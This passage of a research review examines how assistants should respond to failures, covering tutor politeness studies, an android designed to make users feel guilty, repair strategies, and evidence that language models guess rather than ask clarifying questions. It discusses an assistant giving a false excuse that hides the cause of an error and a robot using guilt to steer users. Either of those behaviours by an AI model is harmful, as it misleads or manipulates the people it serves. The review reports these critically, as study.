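Students with the polite tutor averaged 19.5 points on a test of solving problems with the program, and the others averaged 15.6. The difference was larger among the 28 students with no engineering background (18.8 against 14.1) and among the 13 who preferred indirect help (20.4 against 13.0). Students who preferred direct help or had no preference showed no clear difference. The test measured whether students could use software, which is closer to learning how an assistant works than what most learning tests measure.

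The result is fragile, however. The final comparison included only 37 of the 51 participants and was barely significant (p = 0.040). Wang and colleagues had excluded people with extreme personality profiles and people who could do the task without help. The second exclusion would tend to make any tutor look more influential. In 2008, they brought the politeness effect to a wider audience with a journal article.

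Wang and Johnson (2008), in *The Politeness Effect in an Intelligent Foreign Language Tutoring System*, tested this again with software that teaches Iraqi Arabic. The direct version responded to an error with "No", the correct meaning and "Try again." The polite version put part of the blame on the question by opening with "It's usually hard to get answers to this question right", then gave the same meaning and suggested that "we" try again.

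After two hours of lessons, the 25 people with the polite version scored 7.1 on the quizzes and the 25 with the direct version scored 6.6, but the difference wasn't significant. The polite group did significantly better on questions that required a spoken answer (5.1 against 3.6) and somewhat, but not significantly, worse on multiple choice. Their confidence in their ability to learn the language also rose more. People took quizzes only for lessons they had reached, so a higher score could partly mean that they had covered more lessons.

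McLaren, DeLeeuw and Mayer found in *A politeness effect in learning with web-based intelligent tutors* (2011) that the effect of a tutor's politeness depended on what students already knew. College students solved chemistry problems with a polite or a direct tutor and then took two tests. The table gives the polite tutor's advantage in standard deviations, with a minus sign where students with the direct tutor did better.

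| Students' prior knowledge | Immediate test | Delayed test |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| High | −0.47 | −0.13 |

Perhaps students who know little depend more on the tutor and try harder if it seems like a partner, while students who know the subject only want the instruction. But the advantage for beginners didn't reliably carry over to schools. *Polite web-based intelligent tutors* (McLaren, DeLeeuw and Mayer, 2011) tested a similar tutor with 132 high school students in class. Politeness made no difference overall or for students with low prior knowledge. It did help the students who made the most errors while using the tutor, but this result is harder to interpret. The tutor's wording may have affected how many errors students made, so the high-error students in the polite group may have differed from those in the direct group.

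Lin, Raković and colleagues (2024), in *On the role of politeness in online human–human tutoring*, analysed more than 14,000 online conversations between human tutors and students. In those where the student solved the problem, tutors tended to start very politely and become more direct. They may have become direct because the student was close to the answer, so this doesn't show that directness helped. Still, it suggests that an assistant needn't treat a user's later requests as delicately as the first.

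### When taking the blame hides the cause

A reply that spares the user blame can also keep them from learning what to change. Suppose someone asks an assistant to invite Sam Lee to a weekly review but means Sam Ortiz. The assistant invites Sam Lee, and when the user complains, it replies, "Sorry, I misread the name." A user who believes this has no reason to recheck their message and may well write the same name next week.

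If the user has a one-in-four chance of spotting the wrong name after each failure, they will on average send four wrong invitations before they find the problem. If the assistant had replied, "I invited Sam Lee, the name in your message," they would probably have sent only one.

An explanation normally makes an apology more useful, but a false one such as "I misread the name" does more harm here than a bare "my mistake." The bare apology leaves the cause open, so a curious user may still check the message. After a false explanation, the user probably won't, because people usually stop looking once they think they know the cause.

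The same thing can happen with the subject of a task. If a chemistry tutor apologises for an unclear question when the student has misunderstood how to convert units, the student will take the misunderstanding into the next problem.

A defender of undeserved self-blame could answer that people who give up learn nothing. This is a reasonable point, and the Gidget figures allow a rough estimate of how much it might matter. After the first level, 70.7% of players with the self-blaming robot went on, compared with 58.7% of the others. Suppose a comforting but uninformative message had the same effect on quitting. It would produce more learning in total only if each person who stayed learned at least 83% as much as they would have from an informative one:

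58.7 / 70.7 ≈ 0.83

A message that hides the cause of the failure seems unlikely to meet that standard, at least when the user can't find the cause some other way. Gidget's message "I couldn't find anything to ask by that name" blames the robot but still directs the player to the name. Lee writes that both versions of each message contained exactly the same information, so the experiment provides no evidence for apologies that leave out the cause.

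### Content and tone

There is stronger evidence that better information helps people correct errors than that a kinder tone does. In Peck and Fuselier's 1979 pilot, students fixed more bugs when the compiler's messages contained the correction, though those messages also had a clearer layout. Studies have not shown as clear an effect from tone alone, and the research on apologetic error messages mostly concerns how users feel about the program or themselves.

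The symbol experiments support the same conclusion. Keith and colleagues ran a second one in which some people also saw the correct answer after each guess. Among people who didn't see it, those who had failed scored 0.71 standard deviations below those who had succeeded. Among people who did see it, the gap was 0.31 and not statistically significant. The difference between the two gaps wasn't quite significant either (p = 0.084), so this is suggestive evidence that seeing the correct answer helps people recover from failure.

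Failure may be harder to learn from partly because it gives people less direct information. "Correct" confirms the symbol a person has just chosen, whereas "incorrect" requires them to work out and remember the other one. In a later review, *You Think Failure is Hard?*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2022) accept this as a second barrier to learning, alongside the threat to the ego. A kind tone doesn't reduce this second barrier. It is also a bigger problem outside the laboratory, because a user whose request has failed usually has far more than one alternative to consider.

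*Learning from failure* provides the best comparison between rewording feedback and adding an explanation. Changing "your answer" to "the answer" didn't remove the disadvantage of failure, but in a rule-based task, briefly explaining the rule after the feedback did. In some conditions, people who had failed then learned new material better than people who had succeeded. The wording and the explanation were tested in separate experiments, so we can't tell exactly how much more one helped than the other.

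The right content also depends on the reader. In *A Tool (Mis)communication Theory and Adaptive Approach for Supporting Developer Tool Use*, Johnson (2017) matched programming tools' messages to what developers already knew. Developers tended to prefer the matched messages, and experts resolved a larger share of the problems with them, though not all the differences were significant. This may be why direct wording suited McLaren and colleagues' stronger college students, who could act on an instruction without encouragement.

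Good teaching software often improves content and tone together. In *Adaptive Immediate Feedback Can Improve Novice Programming Engagement and Intention to Persist*, Marwan, Gao and colleagues gave beginners immediate feedback as they programmed. The feedback combined corrections with encouragement for correct steps, so either could have produced the benefits. As with Gidget, wanting to continue is also a different outcome from learning more.

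A calendar assistant could similarly explain its rule by adding, "If a person has two meetings that day, I need the time as well." The user could then apply the rule to people other than Sam, whereas "You have two meetings with Sam on Friday" only gives them the answer for this week.

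## Does sharing the blame lead users to phrase requests more clearly?

An assistant that blames users for part of a failure might persuade them to phrase requests more clearly. For example, someone who knows that a calendar assistant needs the time of a meeting, but doesn't bother to type it, might start including it. In a Japanese experiment, people accepted more responsibility for breakdowns when an android shared the blame with them, but the results don't show that they spoke more clearly. There is better evidence for telling people what they can say, which doesn't require blaming them.

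### An android that shares the blame

Uchida and colleagues wanted people to help a robot that often misunderstands them. They argue that users normally blame the robot and make no effort, but would lose interest if the robot always blamed them. Their solution uses reciprocity, the social rule that people repay what others give them. The robot apologises first, which should make the user more willing to accept responsibility for a later breakdown. If the trouble continues, the robot acts annoyed with itself or with the user, which is meant to make the user feel guilty and cooperate.

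They tested this with ERICA, an android that looks like a woman and can show anger and regret on its face. It chatted with 28 people for about ten minutes each, on topics such as jobs, the weather and cartoons. With half of them, it worked through a fixed list of replies, one for each failure:

| Failure | ERICA's reply | Whom it blamed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | A plain request to repeat, such as "Can you say that again?" | Nobody |
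| 3rd | "I'm sorry. I didn't hear you." | Itself |
| 4th | An apology and a request to speak "more clearly and plainly" | Itself |
| 5th | "I didn't hear you. Can you speak more clearly?" | The user |
| 6th | "Please speak louder and more plainly." | The user |
| 7th and 8th | Annoyance at itself and another request to repeat | Itself |
| 9th | "So what?", with annoyance at the user | The user |

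With the other 14 people, ERICA only made plain requests to repeat. Afterwards, everyone used sliders to divide responsibility between themselves and ERICA, both for causing the errors and for improving their manner of speaking. The blame-sharing group assigned significantly more of both to themselves. The difference was about 1.4 standard deviations for causing the errors and 0.9 for needing to improve. Both are large, though small samples often exaggerate effects.

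The blame did not clearly put people off, as these average ratings on a seven-point scale show:

| Question | Plain requests | Shared blame | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want to talk with ERICA again? | 5.07 | 5.43 | 0.36 |
| Do you want to talk with ERICA more? | 4.93 | 5.43 | 0.15 |
| Do you want to talk with ERICA on another day? | 4.43 | 5.64 | 0.020 |
| Did you like ERICA? | 5.36 | 5.00 | 0.33 |
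| Was ERICA actually irritated? | 3.36 | 4.86 | 0.011 |

Uchida and colleagues conclude that their method did not reduce motivation. But with 14 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate drop. The higher score for talking on another day might also be due to chance, since it was one of 13 such comparisons.

### Feeling responsible and speaking clearly

If the people who accepted more responsibility had also spoken more clearly, ERICA should have asked them to repeat themselves less often. It asked 6.6 times on average in the blame-sharing group and 8.2 times in the other, which was not a significant difference. The paper reports p = 0.13, but its averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.29. They are compatible with sharing the blame having an average effect of anywhere from 4.6 fewer requests to 1.4 more.

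Even a definite drop in ERICA's requests would have been weak evidence, because they are a poor measure of how clearly people spoke. ERICA followed a script and looked for expected keywords in each answer. In one example, a user says they are a pilot and then explains that they fly airplanes, but ERICA understands neither answer. Better pronunciation would not have helped, because the script had no reply for pilots. Uchida and colleagues did not compare how fast people spoke or how long their sentences were, which would have been more direct measures.

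The slider results could also have another explanation. ERICA had told people to speak more clearly, and the questionnaire then asked who should improve their manner of speaking, so some people may simply have repeated what they had just heard.

It's also unclear which part of the method had an effect. The blame-sharing ERICA gave advice and showed annoyance as well as assigning blame, and the other version did none of these. No group heard only self-blame or only user-blame. Uchida and colleagues left those versions out because earlier research suggested they would work badly. Without them, the experiment can't show that alternating is better than always apologising, or that reciprocity had anything to do with the result. Anyone who had four or fewer failures never heard ERICA blame them.

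A laboratory demonstration in the same paper suggests that users may try to speak more clearly without being blamed. ERICA apologised to a man and asked him to repeat himself. He wondered aloud whether he should use standard Japanese, then slowed from 5.4 to 4.1 morae per second (a mora is a unit of Japanese speech, usually shorter than an English syllable). After another request, he shortened a description of his employer to "a manufacturer of valves". ERICA had not suggested that he was at fault. His changes did little to help, because ERICA failed to understand "valves" too, told him that he looked young and asked if he was a student.

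### Guilt as a tool

Uchida and colleagues write that a robot's poor understanding of language generally causes these breakdowns. Their method therefore tries to make people feel guilty about something that is mostly not their fault.

The guilt is mild and may benefit the user, since speaking more plainly to ERICA should lead to a better conversation. People also often sigh at one another for similar reasons. But users can cooperate without feeling guilty, just as people speak slowly to a friend who is hard of hearing without thinking that they caused the difficulty. ERICA could ask for similar help by explaining that it understands short sentences best, which would be true and would tell people what to do.

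The method also treats people unequally. ERICA's replies get harsher as failures add up, so the people it mishears most often will get the most blame. A robot that misheard non-native speakers as often as Bohus and Rudnicky's booking system did would scold them more than native speakers who tried just as hard. Uchida and colleagues mention older people and children as possible users of conversational robots, and both groups may find it hard to tell a robot's limitations from their own.

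ERICA's apologies are meant partly to make users feel they owe it something in return. A user who knew this would have good reason to discount the apology, and perhaps to resent it.

A benefit to users might outweigh some of these objections, but the experiment didn't establish one. Uchida and colleagues say it isn't clear whether people felt guilt or shame, or whether such feelings affected what they did.

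### What people do after a breakdown

Users already try to fix most breakdowns, so a lack of effort may not be the main obstacle. For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) put Amazon's Alexa in 15 homes for four weeks and recorded what people said to it. Of 2,552 requests, 632 went wrong. Users had made a mistake in only 72 of these, usually by calling the device "Alexis" or not finishing a sentence.

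The most common response was to repeat the request, which happened 373 times. Mahmood and colleagues also grouped the errors into 346 separate breakdowns, each consisting of a first error and any failed retries. People did not retry in 108 of these breakdowns and did in the other 238. The first retry solved the problem in 107 cases, and people gave up after it in another 43. They tried a second time in the remaining 88, which worked in only 26.

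About a quarter of requests failed, and this rate did not clearly improve with practice over the four weeks. Alexa's stock reply, "Sorry, I don't know about that", neither blames nor helps anyone. One woman tried to stop a medicine reminder by telling Alexa that she had taken her medicine. She said it again, then tried "Cancel medicine", and finally succeeded with "Cancel the alert". A reply such as "To stop this, say 'stop'" would have given her the command she needed, whereas making her feel responsible would not have.

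Guessing of this kind seems to be common. In *Patterns for How Users Overcome Obstacles in Voice User Interfaces*, Myers, Furqan and colleagues watched 12 people use a voice-controlled calendar over three sessions. The participants tended to guess instead of using the visual aids or what they remembered. *Resilient Chatbots* (Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports that their tactics included exaggerating their pronunciation, simplifying the request and adding information. Exaggerated or louder speech can be harder to recognise, because recognisers are built for ordinary speech.

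Callers to Bohus and Rudnicky's system rephrased about 45% of the time after it failed to understand them, and repeated themselves about 20% of the time. Neither response was significantly more successful, so rephrasing a request doesn't necessarily make it clearer to the system.

People who write to language models also tend to take action. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. About half contained some friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. In these conversations, users most often did the following:

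| What the user did | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| Repaired the problem directly, for example by correcting the model or supplying missing material | 49.7% |
| Reworded or resubmitted the request | 22.3% |
| Started again in the same conversation | 0.8% |

Direct repair had a productive outcome in 61.8% of cases, while rewording was more likely than other responses to make no progress. This fits the Friday case, where no rewording of "my Friday meeting with Sam" works, but "3 p.m." solves the problem. The comparison doesn't prove that repair works better, because people may reword mainly when they don't know what went wrong.

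Shao and colleagues also classified the source of friction in these conversations. It was the model alone in 38.6% and the user alone in 19.4%. In the remaining 42.0%, the model misinterpreted a request because it was underspecified. An honest reply would therefore often share the blame, and accuracy is a better reason to do so than making the user feel indebted. However, a language model assigned the labels, and Shao and colleagues had checked each kind of label against their own judgement on only ten conversations.

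In the same data, requests for high-stakes tasks scored 1.21 times as high for specific language as requests for trivial ones, although nobody had scolded the users. This suggests that people write more carefully when they have a reason to, though they may also have more details to give when a task is important.

Conversation logs are less informative about people who give up. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) points out that someone may leave because they got what they wanted or because they saw no point in continuing.

 

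Long conversations are also an ambiguous sign of failure. *MonitrLLM* (2026) found that people reported a failure in 30.0% of conversations where they had written a follow-up and in 12.0% of those where they hadn't, so most follow-ups didn't come from failures. Anger is a clearer sign of trouble. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) found that messages to ChatGPT such as "thats still wrong" were among the strongest predictors that a person would stop engaging. If the assistant replies by blaming the user, the user may leave before trying a clearer request.

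### Replies that tell people what to say

Bohus and Rudnicky ran the most useful comparison of replies. For one group of callers, their booking system chose one of ten replies at random whenever it failed to understand the caller. They then checked whether it correctly understood the caller's next turn.

| Reply | Next turn understood |
|---|---|
| Move on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Apologise, explain the state of the booking and list what the caller can say | 58.5% |
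| "Sorry, I didn't catch that", then list what the caller can say | 56.5% |
| Repeat the question | 49.2% |
| Apologise, explain what the system is asking and list what the caller can say | 48.6% |
| Ask the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Apologise and ask the question at greater length | 37.7% |
| "Sorry, I'm not sure I understood what you said" | 35.7% |
| Ask the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stay silent | 31.2% |

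The third and eighth replies both begin with "Sorry", and neither accuses the caller. The main difference is that the third gives callers examples of what they can say, such as "I want a small room", and it succeeded 21 percentage points more often. An apology without such examples had no visible benefit. Repeating the question did significantly better than apologising and asking it at greater length, though the extra length may explain the worse result.

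None of the ten replies blamed the caller, so the results can't show whether blame would have had any further effect. They also cover only the next turn, and a caller who copies "I want a small room" has not necessarily learned how to phrase the next booking. Moving on to a different question may have worked so well because the new question was easier to answer.

Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues asked which kinds of help people prefer. They showed 203 people pairs of conversations in which a chatbot misunderstood a request. In the banking version, a user wanted to add their daughter to a credit card, and the chatbot thought they wanted to add a new card. It then used one of eight strategies. Some of them would look like this in the Friday case:

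| Strategy | In the Friday case | Guidance for the next request |
|---|---|---|
| Options | "10 a.m., 3 p.m. or neither?" | The user sees the detail that separates the meetings |
| Unknown words | "I don't know the word 'shift'." | The user learns which word to avoid |
| Confirmation | "Do you want to move the 10 a.m.?" | The user sees one interpretation |
| Repeat | "I didn't understand. What can I do for you?" | None |

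People preferred being offered options to every other strategy. Their second choice was for the chatbot to point out the words it didn't know. Some said that explanations like these taught them how to talk to the chatbot, but others thought it seemed less competent when an explanation showed that it didn't know simple words.

Ashktorab and colleagues note that people in their study preferred the chatbot to make the repair, whereas in human conversation speakers usually correct themselves. One reason they suggest is that people care less about appearing at fault in front of a machine. If they're right, blame from a chatbot may also motivate people less than blame from a person would. But the preference could instead be explained by clicking on an option being less work than typing.

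This study can't show which strategy makes people phrase requests better, because the user in every conversation typed the same improved request whatever the chatbot had replied. Evidence from a working chatbot is less encouraging than the preferences. *Break, Repair, Learn, Break Less* (Foosherian, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2022) cites a customer service study by Følstad and Taylor in which a chatbot expressed uncertainty and suggested alternatives. The chatbot gave fewer wrong answers, but these changes had no major effect on how the conversations went or ended.

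Offering options resolves a misunderstanding but doesn't settle whether the agent or the user should adapt to prevent the next one. Foosherian and colleagues put this question to 26 factory workers in Italy and the Netherlands. The workers read conversations in which an agent failed to recognise a term, offered two alternatives and was told which was right. The agent then said it would learn the worker's term, asked the worker to use the agent's term in future, or did both.

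The workers tended to prefer both sharing the learning (61.3%) and leaving it to the agent (60.7%) over doing it all themselves. They were almost evenly split between sharing it and leaving it to the agent (50.6%). Foosherian and colleagues report all three results as highly significant, which can't be right for a sample of this size. If the workers had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10, which is close to 61.3%, would occur about a third of the time.

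An agent can also ask both sides to learn without blaming either. For example, "I'll remember that you call it the mixer, and you can also use its number" gives the agent and the worker each something to do. The agent has to keep its promise, because if it forgets the term, it has misled the worker about whether they still need to adapt.

### Would "say which meeting" work without blame?

The booking system's results suggest that guidance can work without blaming the user. Whether blame adds anything probably depends on why the user left the detail out. Someone who has forgotten the 10 a.m. meeting doesn't know that the time matters, and blame won't remind them. But if they know about both meetings and just didn't bother to type "3 p.m.", they might make more effort after hearing that the mistake was partly theirs. Criticism could also draw people's attention to themselves and away from the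 advice.

An experiment could separate the effect of blame from the effect of guidance. All participants would use a calendar assistant that moved the wrong one of two matching meetings and then said "That was the wrong meeting." One group would read only that. The other three groups would also read "That was my fault", "That was your fault" or "That was partly my fault and partly yours." Half of each group would then read "When two meetings fit, please include the time." The assistant would show no annoyance and give no other advice, so the eight versions would differ only in blame and guidance.

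Participants would then make new requests, some of which matched two meetings. Bohus and Rudnicky gave callers their tasks as pictures so that the instructions wouldn't influence their wording, which would work here too. The main measure would be how often participants included the time when it was needed. Researchers should also count how often participants included it when it wasn't, since adding the time to every request is unnecessary work. Repeating the test a week later would show whether the effect lasted.

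A study could also test reciprocity by having the assistant fail twice. One group would hear it blame itself and then the user, and another would hear the same two replies in the opposite order. If an apology makes people more willing to accept blame, the first group should phrase their requests more clearly afterwards.

The experiment would need far more people than the ERICA study. If 50% of people included the time in a later request after guidance alone, and 60% did after guidance with blame, researchers would need about 390 people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

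A study of this question would also have to count the people who quit. For example, 100 people might read a reply that blames them for leaving out the time, and 20 might quit. If 48 of the remaining 80 include the time in their next request, the rate is 60%. If another 100 people read the same advice without blame, all of them stay, and 55 include the time, the rate is 55%. Blame would then look more effective among the people who stayed, although it produced seven fewer clear requests.

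## Do clarifying questions avoid the need for blame?

If an assistant asks whether to move the 10 a.m. or the 3 p.m. meeting before it moves either, there is no wrong move to blame anyone for. But language models often guess instead of asking. When they do ask, people seem to check the result less carefully, so they can more easily miss errors that the question didn't cover.

If an agent asks a clarifying question such as "The 10 a.m. or the 3 p.m.?" after a failed attempt, it can suggest that the user's message was at fault. If the agent asks before trying, the question still interrupts the user, but nothing has gone wrong yet, so most people probably won't take it as criticism.

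A clarifying question also resolves only the ambiguity it addresses. "Move my Friday meeting with Sam to next week" omits both the time of the old meeting and the new day. If the agent asks only which meeting to move and the user answers "the 3 p.m.," the agent may still move it to Monday when the user wanted Friday.

### What missing details cost

To measure how much unstated details matter, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 questions that people had posted with pictures on Korean websites and paired each with an explicit version. One person posted a photo of a ceiling fitting and asked how to remove "this". The explicit version asked how to remove the metal part left behind by a white ceiling hook. Six models scored 8 to 22 percentage points higher on the explicit versions. GPT-5 rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2% to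 43.0%.

Searching the web only partly made up for the details missing from the original questions. It raised GPT-5's score on them by 7.6 points, less than explicit wording did without a search. But asking the user for those details might not have produced the full gain from explicit wording either, because another model, GPT-5.1, wrote the explicit versions with access to the picture and could name things that the user didn't know how to describe.

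### How often models ask

In the chat logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied in 2025, assistants were three times less likely than users to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. The difference in roles probably doesn't explain the whole gap in follow-ups. Users naturally make more requests like "Can you make it longer?", which count as follow-ups, but when humans played the assistant, users made only 1.7 times as many follow-ups as their partners. Instead of asking, the language models often wrote more than the user had requested (in 45% of their turns).

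Shaikh and colleagues also built a test called RIFTS from real opening messages, some as vague as "I need to remove a heart". Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked a suitable question in about 2% of the cases that called for one. They did almost perfectly when no question was needed, but any model that rarely asks questions would do well on those cases.

An earlier model, GPT-3.5, also rarely asked for clarification. For *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had it take over one side of recorded human conversations. It was 77.5% less likely than the people it replaced to clarify, follow up or acknowledge what the other person had said. In English lessons, it asked for clarification in 0.6% of its replies, compared with 3.8% for the teachers.

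Tests from 2026 gave a wider range of results. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) removed the person or thing that a factual question was about. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) used ambiguous factual questions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took details out of computer tasks or made them vague. The research agents in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* had to search for sources and write long reports from incomplete requests.

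| Study | Systems | How often they asked |
|---|---|---|
| Sadi and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Nemotron 3 Super | 33.7%, including refusals |
| Su and Cardie | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B | At most about 5% |
| Huang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, GLM-5.3 | 8.5% to 26.6%, depending on the software that ran the model |
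| *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* | DR Tulu, GPT-5.4 with search tools, Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.2% to 18.1% when all the key details were missing |

The five models in the top row had similar rates, between 31.7% and 35.9%. Sadi and colleagues gave them 142 questions in full and in shortened form. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the models answered a shortened question instead of asking for clarification, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. Only 27 of 471 answers (5.7%) told the user what the model had assumed or that something was missing.

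Almost half of these answers were right, perhaps because some of the shortened questions still contained enough information or because the models recognised well-known quiz questions. The instructions also called for concise answers, which may have discouraged the models from asking clarifying questions.

Su and Cardie tested whether models fail to ask because they don't notice ambiguity. One of their examples is "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most models correctly labelled 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge whether they were ambiguous, but the same models almost always responded without asking for clarification when told to answer them. They asked even less often when they also received relevant passages from Wikipedia.

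Those percentages overstate the models' judgement, because the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. A model that labelled every question ambiguous would catch all the ambiguous ones without being able to tell them from the clear ones. So models may sometimes fail to ask a clarifying question because they are poor at recognising when one is needed. These are also older models. The newest models in Zhao and colleagues' tests never acted when their search showed two matching records.

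A wrong guess wastes more work when an agent runs for a long time before the user sees anything. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removing all the key details from requests lowered the quality of research agents' reports by between 26% and 65%. One request concerned an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of the operation, the agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. The citations in such reports were not significantly less accurate, so the report could still be well sourced, and the user would have to read it to discover that it was about the wrong problem.

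Stating an assumption didn't prevent the loss of quality. In three of four comparisons, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no sign of noticing the gap, perhaps because agents mostly stated assumptions when requests were especially unclear. A stated assumption can still save the user from reading to the end, a benefit these quality scores don't measure.

How often an agent asks clarifying questions depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. Huang and colleagues ran each of their five models with four programs that manage an agent's instructions and tools. Agents asked clarifying questions in 26.6% of runs with NullClaw and in 8.5–10.7% with the other three programs. A company might therefore be able to make its assistant ask more often without retraining the model.

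Agents rarely asked about rules that the request didn't mention, such as a ban on opening certain information. They finished 77.5% of the tasks that had an unstated rule, but broke a rule in every one. Huang and colleagues estimated what would happen if every agent that asked a question then did as well as it had with full instructions. Success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a rule was missing. When a request gives no hint that a rule exists, the agent has little reason to ask, so it seems unfair to blame it for all of these failures.

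People don't always ask either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examined 100 conversations in which one person told another what to build in *Minecraft*. The builders hardly ever asked what an ambiguous phrase such as "the previous one" referred to. They usually built something, let their partner object and then asked "like that?" Language models asked about such phrases more often than the builders did, but less often about the task itself. Acting first makes sense when a block takes a second to move, and it would also suit an assistant whose actions the user can see and easily undo.

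### Why models guess

One explanation is that the people who compare replies for preference training judge them too early to see the benefit of a clarifying question, which appears only after the user has replied. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that these people favour a complete answer over a question, even if the answer assumes too much.

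Their remedy is to continue the conversation before choosing which reply to favour in training. Suppose three people ask "Who played Annie?", each meaning a different film. An answer about the 1982 film is right for one of them, so it scores 1/3. If the model asks "Which film?" and then answers all three correctly, asking scores 3/3 and training favours it. If all three people mean the 1982 film, both replies score 3/3. Training favours the direct answer when scores are tied, so the model learns not to ask when there is nothing to clarify.

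Zhang and colleagues used language models to play the users and trained three small models, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The new method improved F1, a measure that combines how many of the expected answers a model finds with how many of its answers are right, by 4–5 points over standard preference training. But the tie rule puts almost no penalty on asking a question. If 19 out of 20 people mean the 1982 film, the direct answer scores 95% and the question can score 100%, so training would favour asking even though 19 of the 20 didn't need the question.

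Tests that count only right answers create a similar incentive. Sadi and colleagues cite an argument by Adam Kalai and colleagues that such scoring rewards guessing. A guess with a one-in-five chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while a question scores zero. If wrong answers were scored −1, the guess would average −0.6 and asking would be better.

Sadi and colleagues came close to making this mistake. Their two raters agreed closely with each other, but both at first scored requests for missing information as answers, mostly wrong ones. A later check changed 238 labels on the shortened questions, and these changes account for nearly all the clarifications and refusals in the final count. Without the check, the models would have appeared to hardly ever ask for missing information. Sadi and colleagues now recommend that tests record clarification as a separate outcome and give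 credit for it.

Su and Cardie likewise argue that training rewards models for replies that people rate as helpful, and that developers should reward them for asking questions and admitting uncertainty. They didn't train a model this way. The 2023 study of GPT-3.5 offers more direct, though modest, evidence that preference training discourages questions. It also compared versions of another model, Mistral, before and after preference training. In emotional support conversations, follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of replies to 16.0%, but the margins of error overlap. Requests for clarification were below 1% in both versions.

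Training can also make questions more useful. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) describes a model trained to ask for information that would improve a piece of writing. For a lesson plan, it asked how to adapt the lesson to students' needs, while other models mostly asked generic questions about learning outcomes or activities. Human raters favoured its questions by 42% and its finished outlines by 28%. Several such methods exist, but *Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that clarifying "remains scarce in practice".

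A simpler remedy is to tell the model when to ask. Shaikh and colleagues trained a small model to predict from the user's first message whether the user would later have to correct or clarify something. When it predicted this, they added an instruction to ask for clarification. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on RIFTS to 54%, while no model without the instruction scored above 27%. The test is biased towards the method because they had used similar predictors to choose the messages for RIFTS. On ordinary messages, the predictor was only somewhat better than chance.

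### People who answer questions check less

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Is That Clear?* that even a good question has a side effect. They recruited 180 people online to plan three everyday decisions each, such as renting a flat or arranging a group dinner, with help from an assistant. The assistant asked half of them two questions before recommending a plan and gave the other half a plan straight away.

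Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with a preference the participant hadn't yet expressed. In one scenario, a smart lock had to be in place within a week, but the participant could either install it themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about preferences in two of the three parts and followed the answers. When it didn't ask, it picked a preference at random.

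Each participant received one sound plan and two flawed ones. Each flawed plan broke one requirement, for example by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the error by comparing the plan with them. They then chose to use the plan as it was or ask for changes.

| Average result | No questions | Two questions first |
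|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Reported trust in the assistant did not differ significantly, even though people accepted more of its plans. People who had answered questions named the error in their written requests less often (30% against 38%), but this difference could be due to chance.

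Some of the extra acceptance is what a good question should achieve. People who hadn't answered questions often received a plan that ignored their preferences, so they had good reason to change it. Requests based on personal preference fell from 19% of plans to 11% when the assistant asked first. But people also accepted more broken requirements.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how much its errors matter. For every 100 sound plans, the questions saved 15 changes. For every 100 flawed plans, they led people to accept 13 more. Suppose that accepting a flawed plan does ten times as much harm as changing a sound one. If f is the share of plans that are flawed, the questions then do more good than harm as long as

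15 × (1 − f) > 10 × 13 × f

This holds when fewer than about 10% of plans are flawed, but in the experiment two-thirds were. The calculation also favors the questions, because it counts every change to a sound plan as a waste even though some of those changes suited the participant better.

Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a flawed plan unchanged when the error was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They named the error in 23% of cases when it was in a part the assistant had asked about and 37% when it was not. Among people who had answered no questions, 39% accepted a flawed plan unchanged. This is close to the 43%, so most of the extra acceptance involved parts the assistant had asked about.

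These errors never contradicted the person's answer. Someone who chose to install the lock themselves got a self-installation plan, but with a late delivery. Similarly, in the Friday request, a user who has just said which meeting to move might see "3 p.m. with Sam" in the confirmation and not notice that the new day is wrong.

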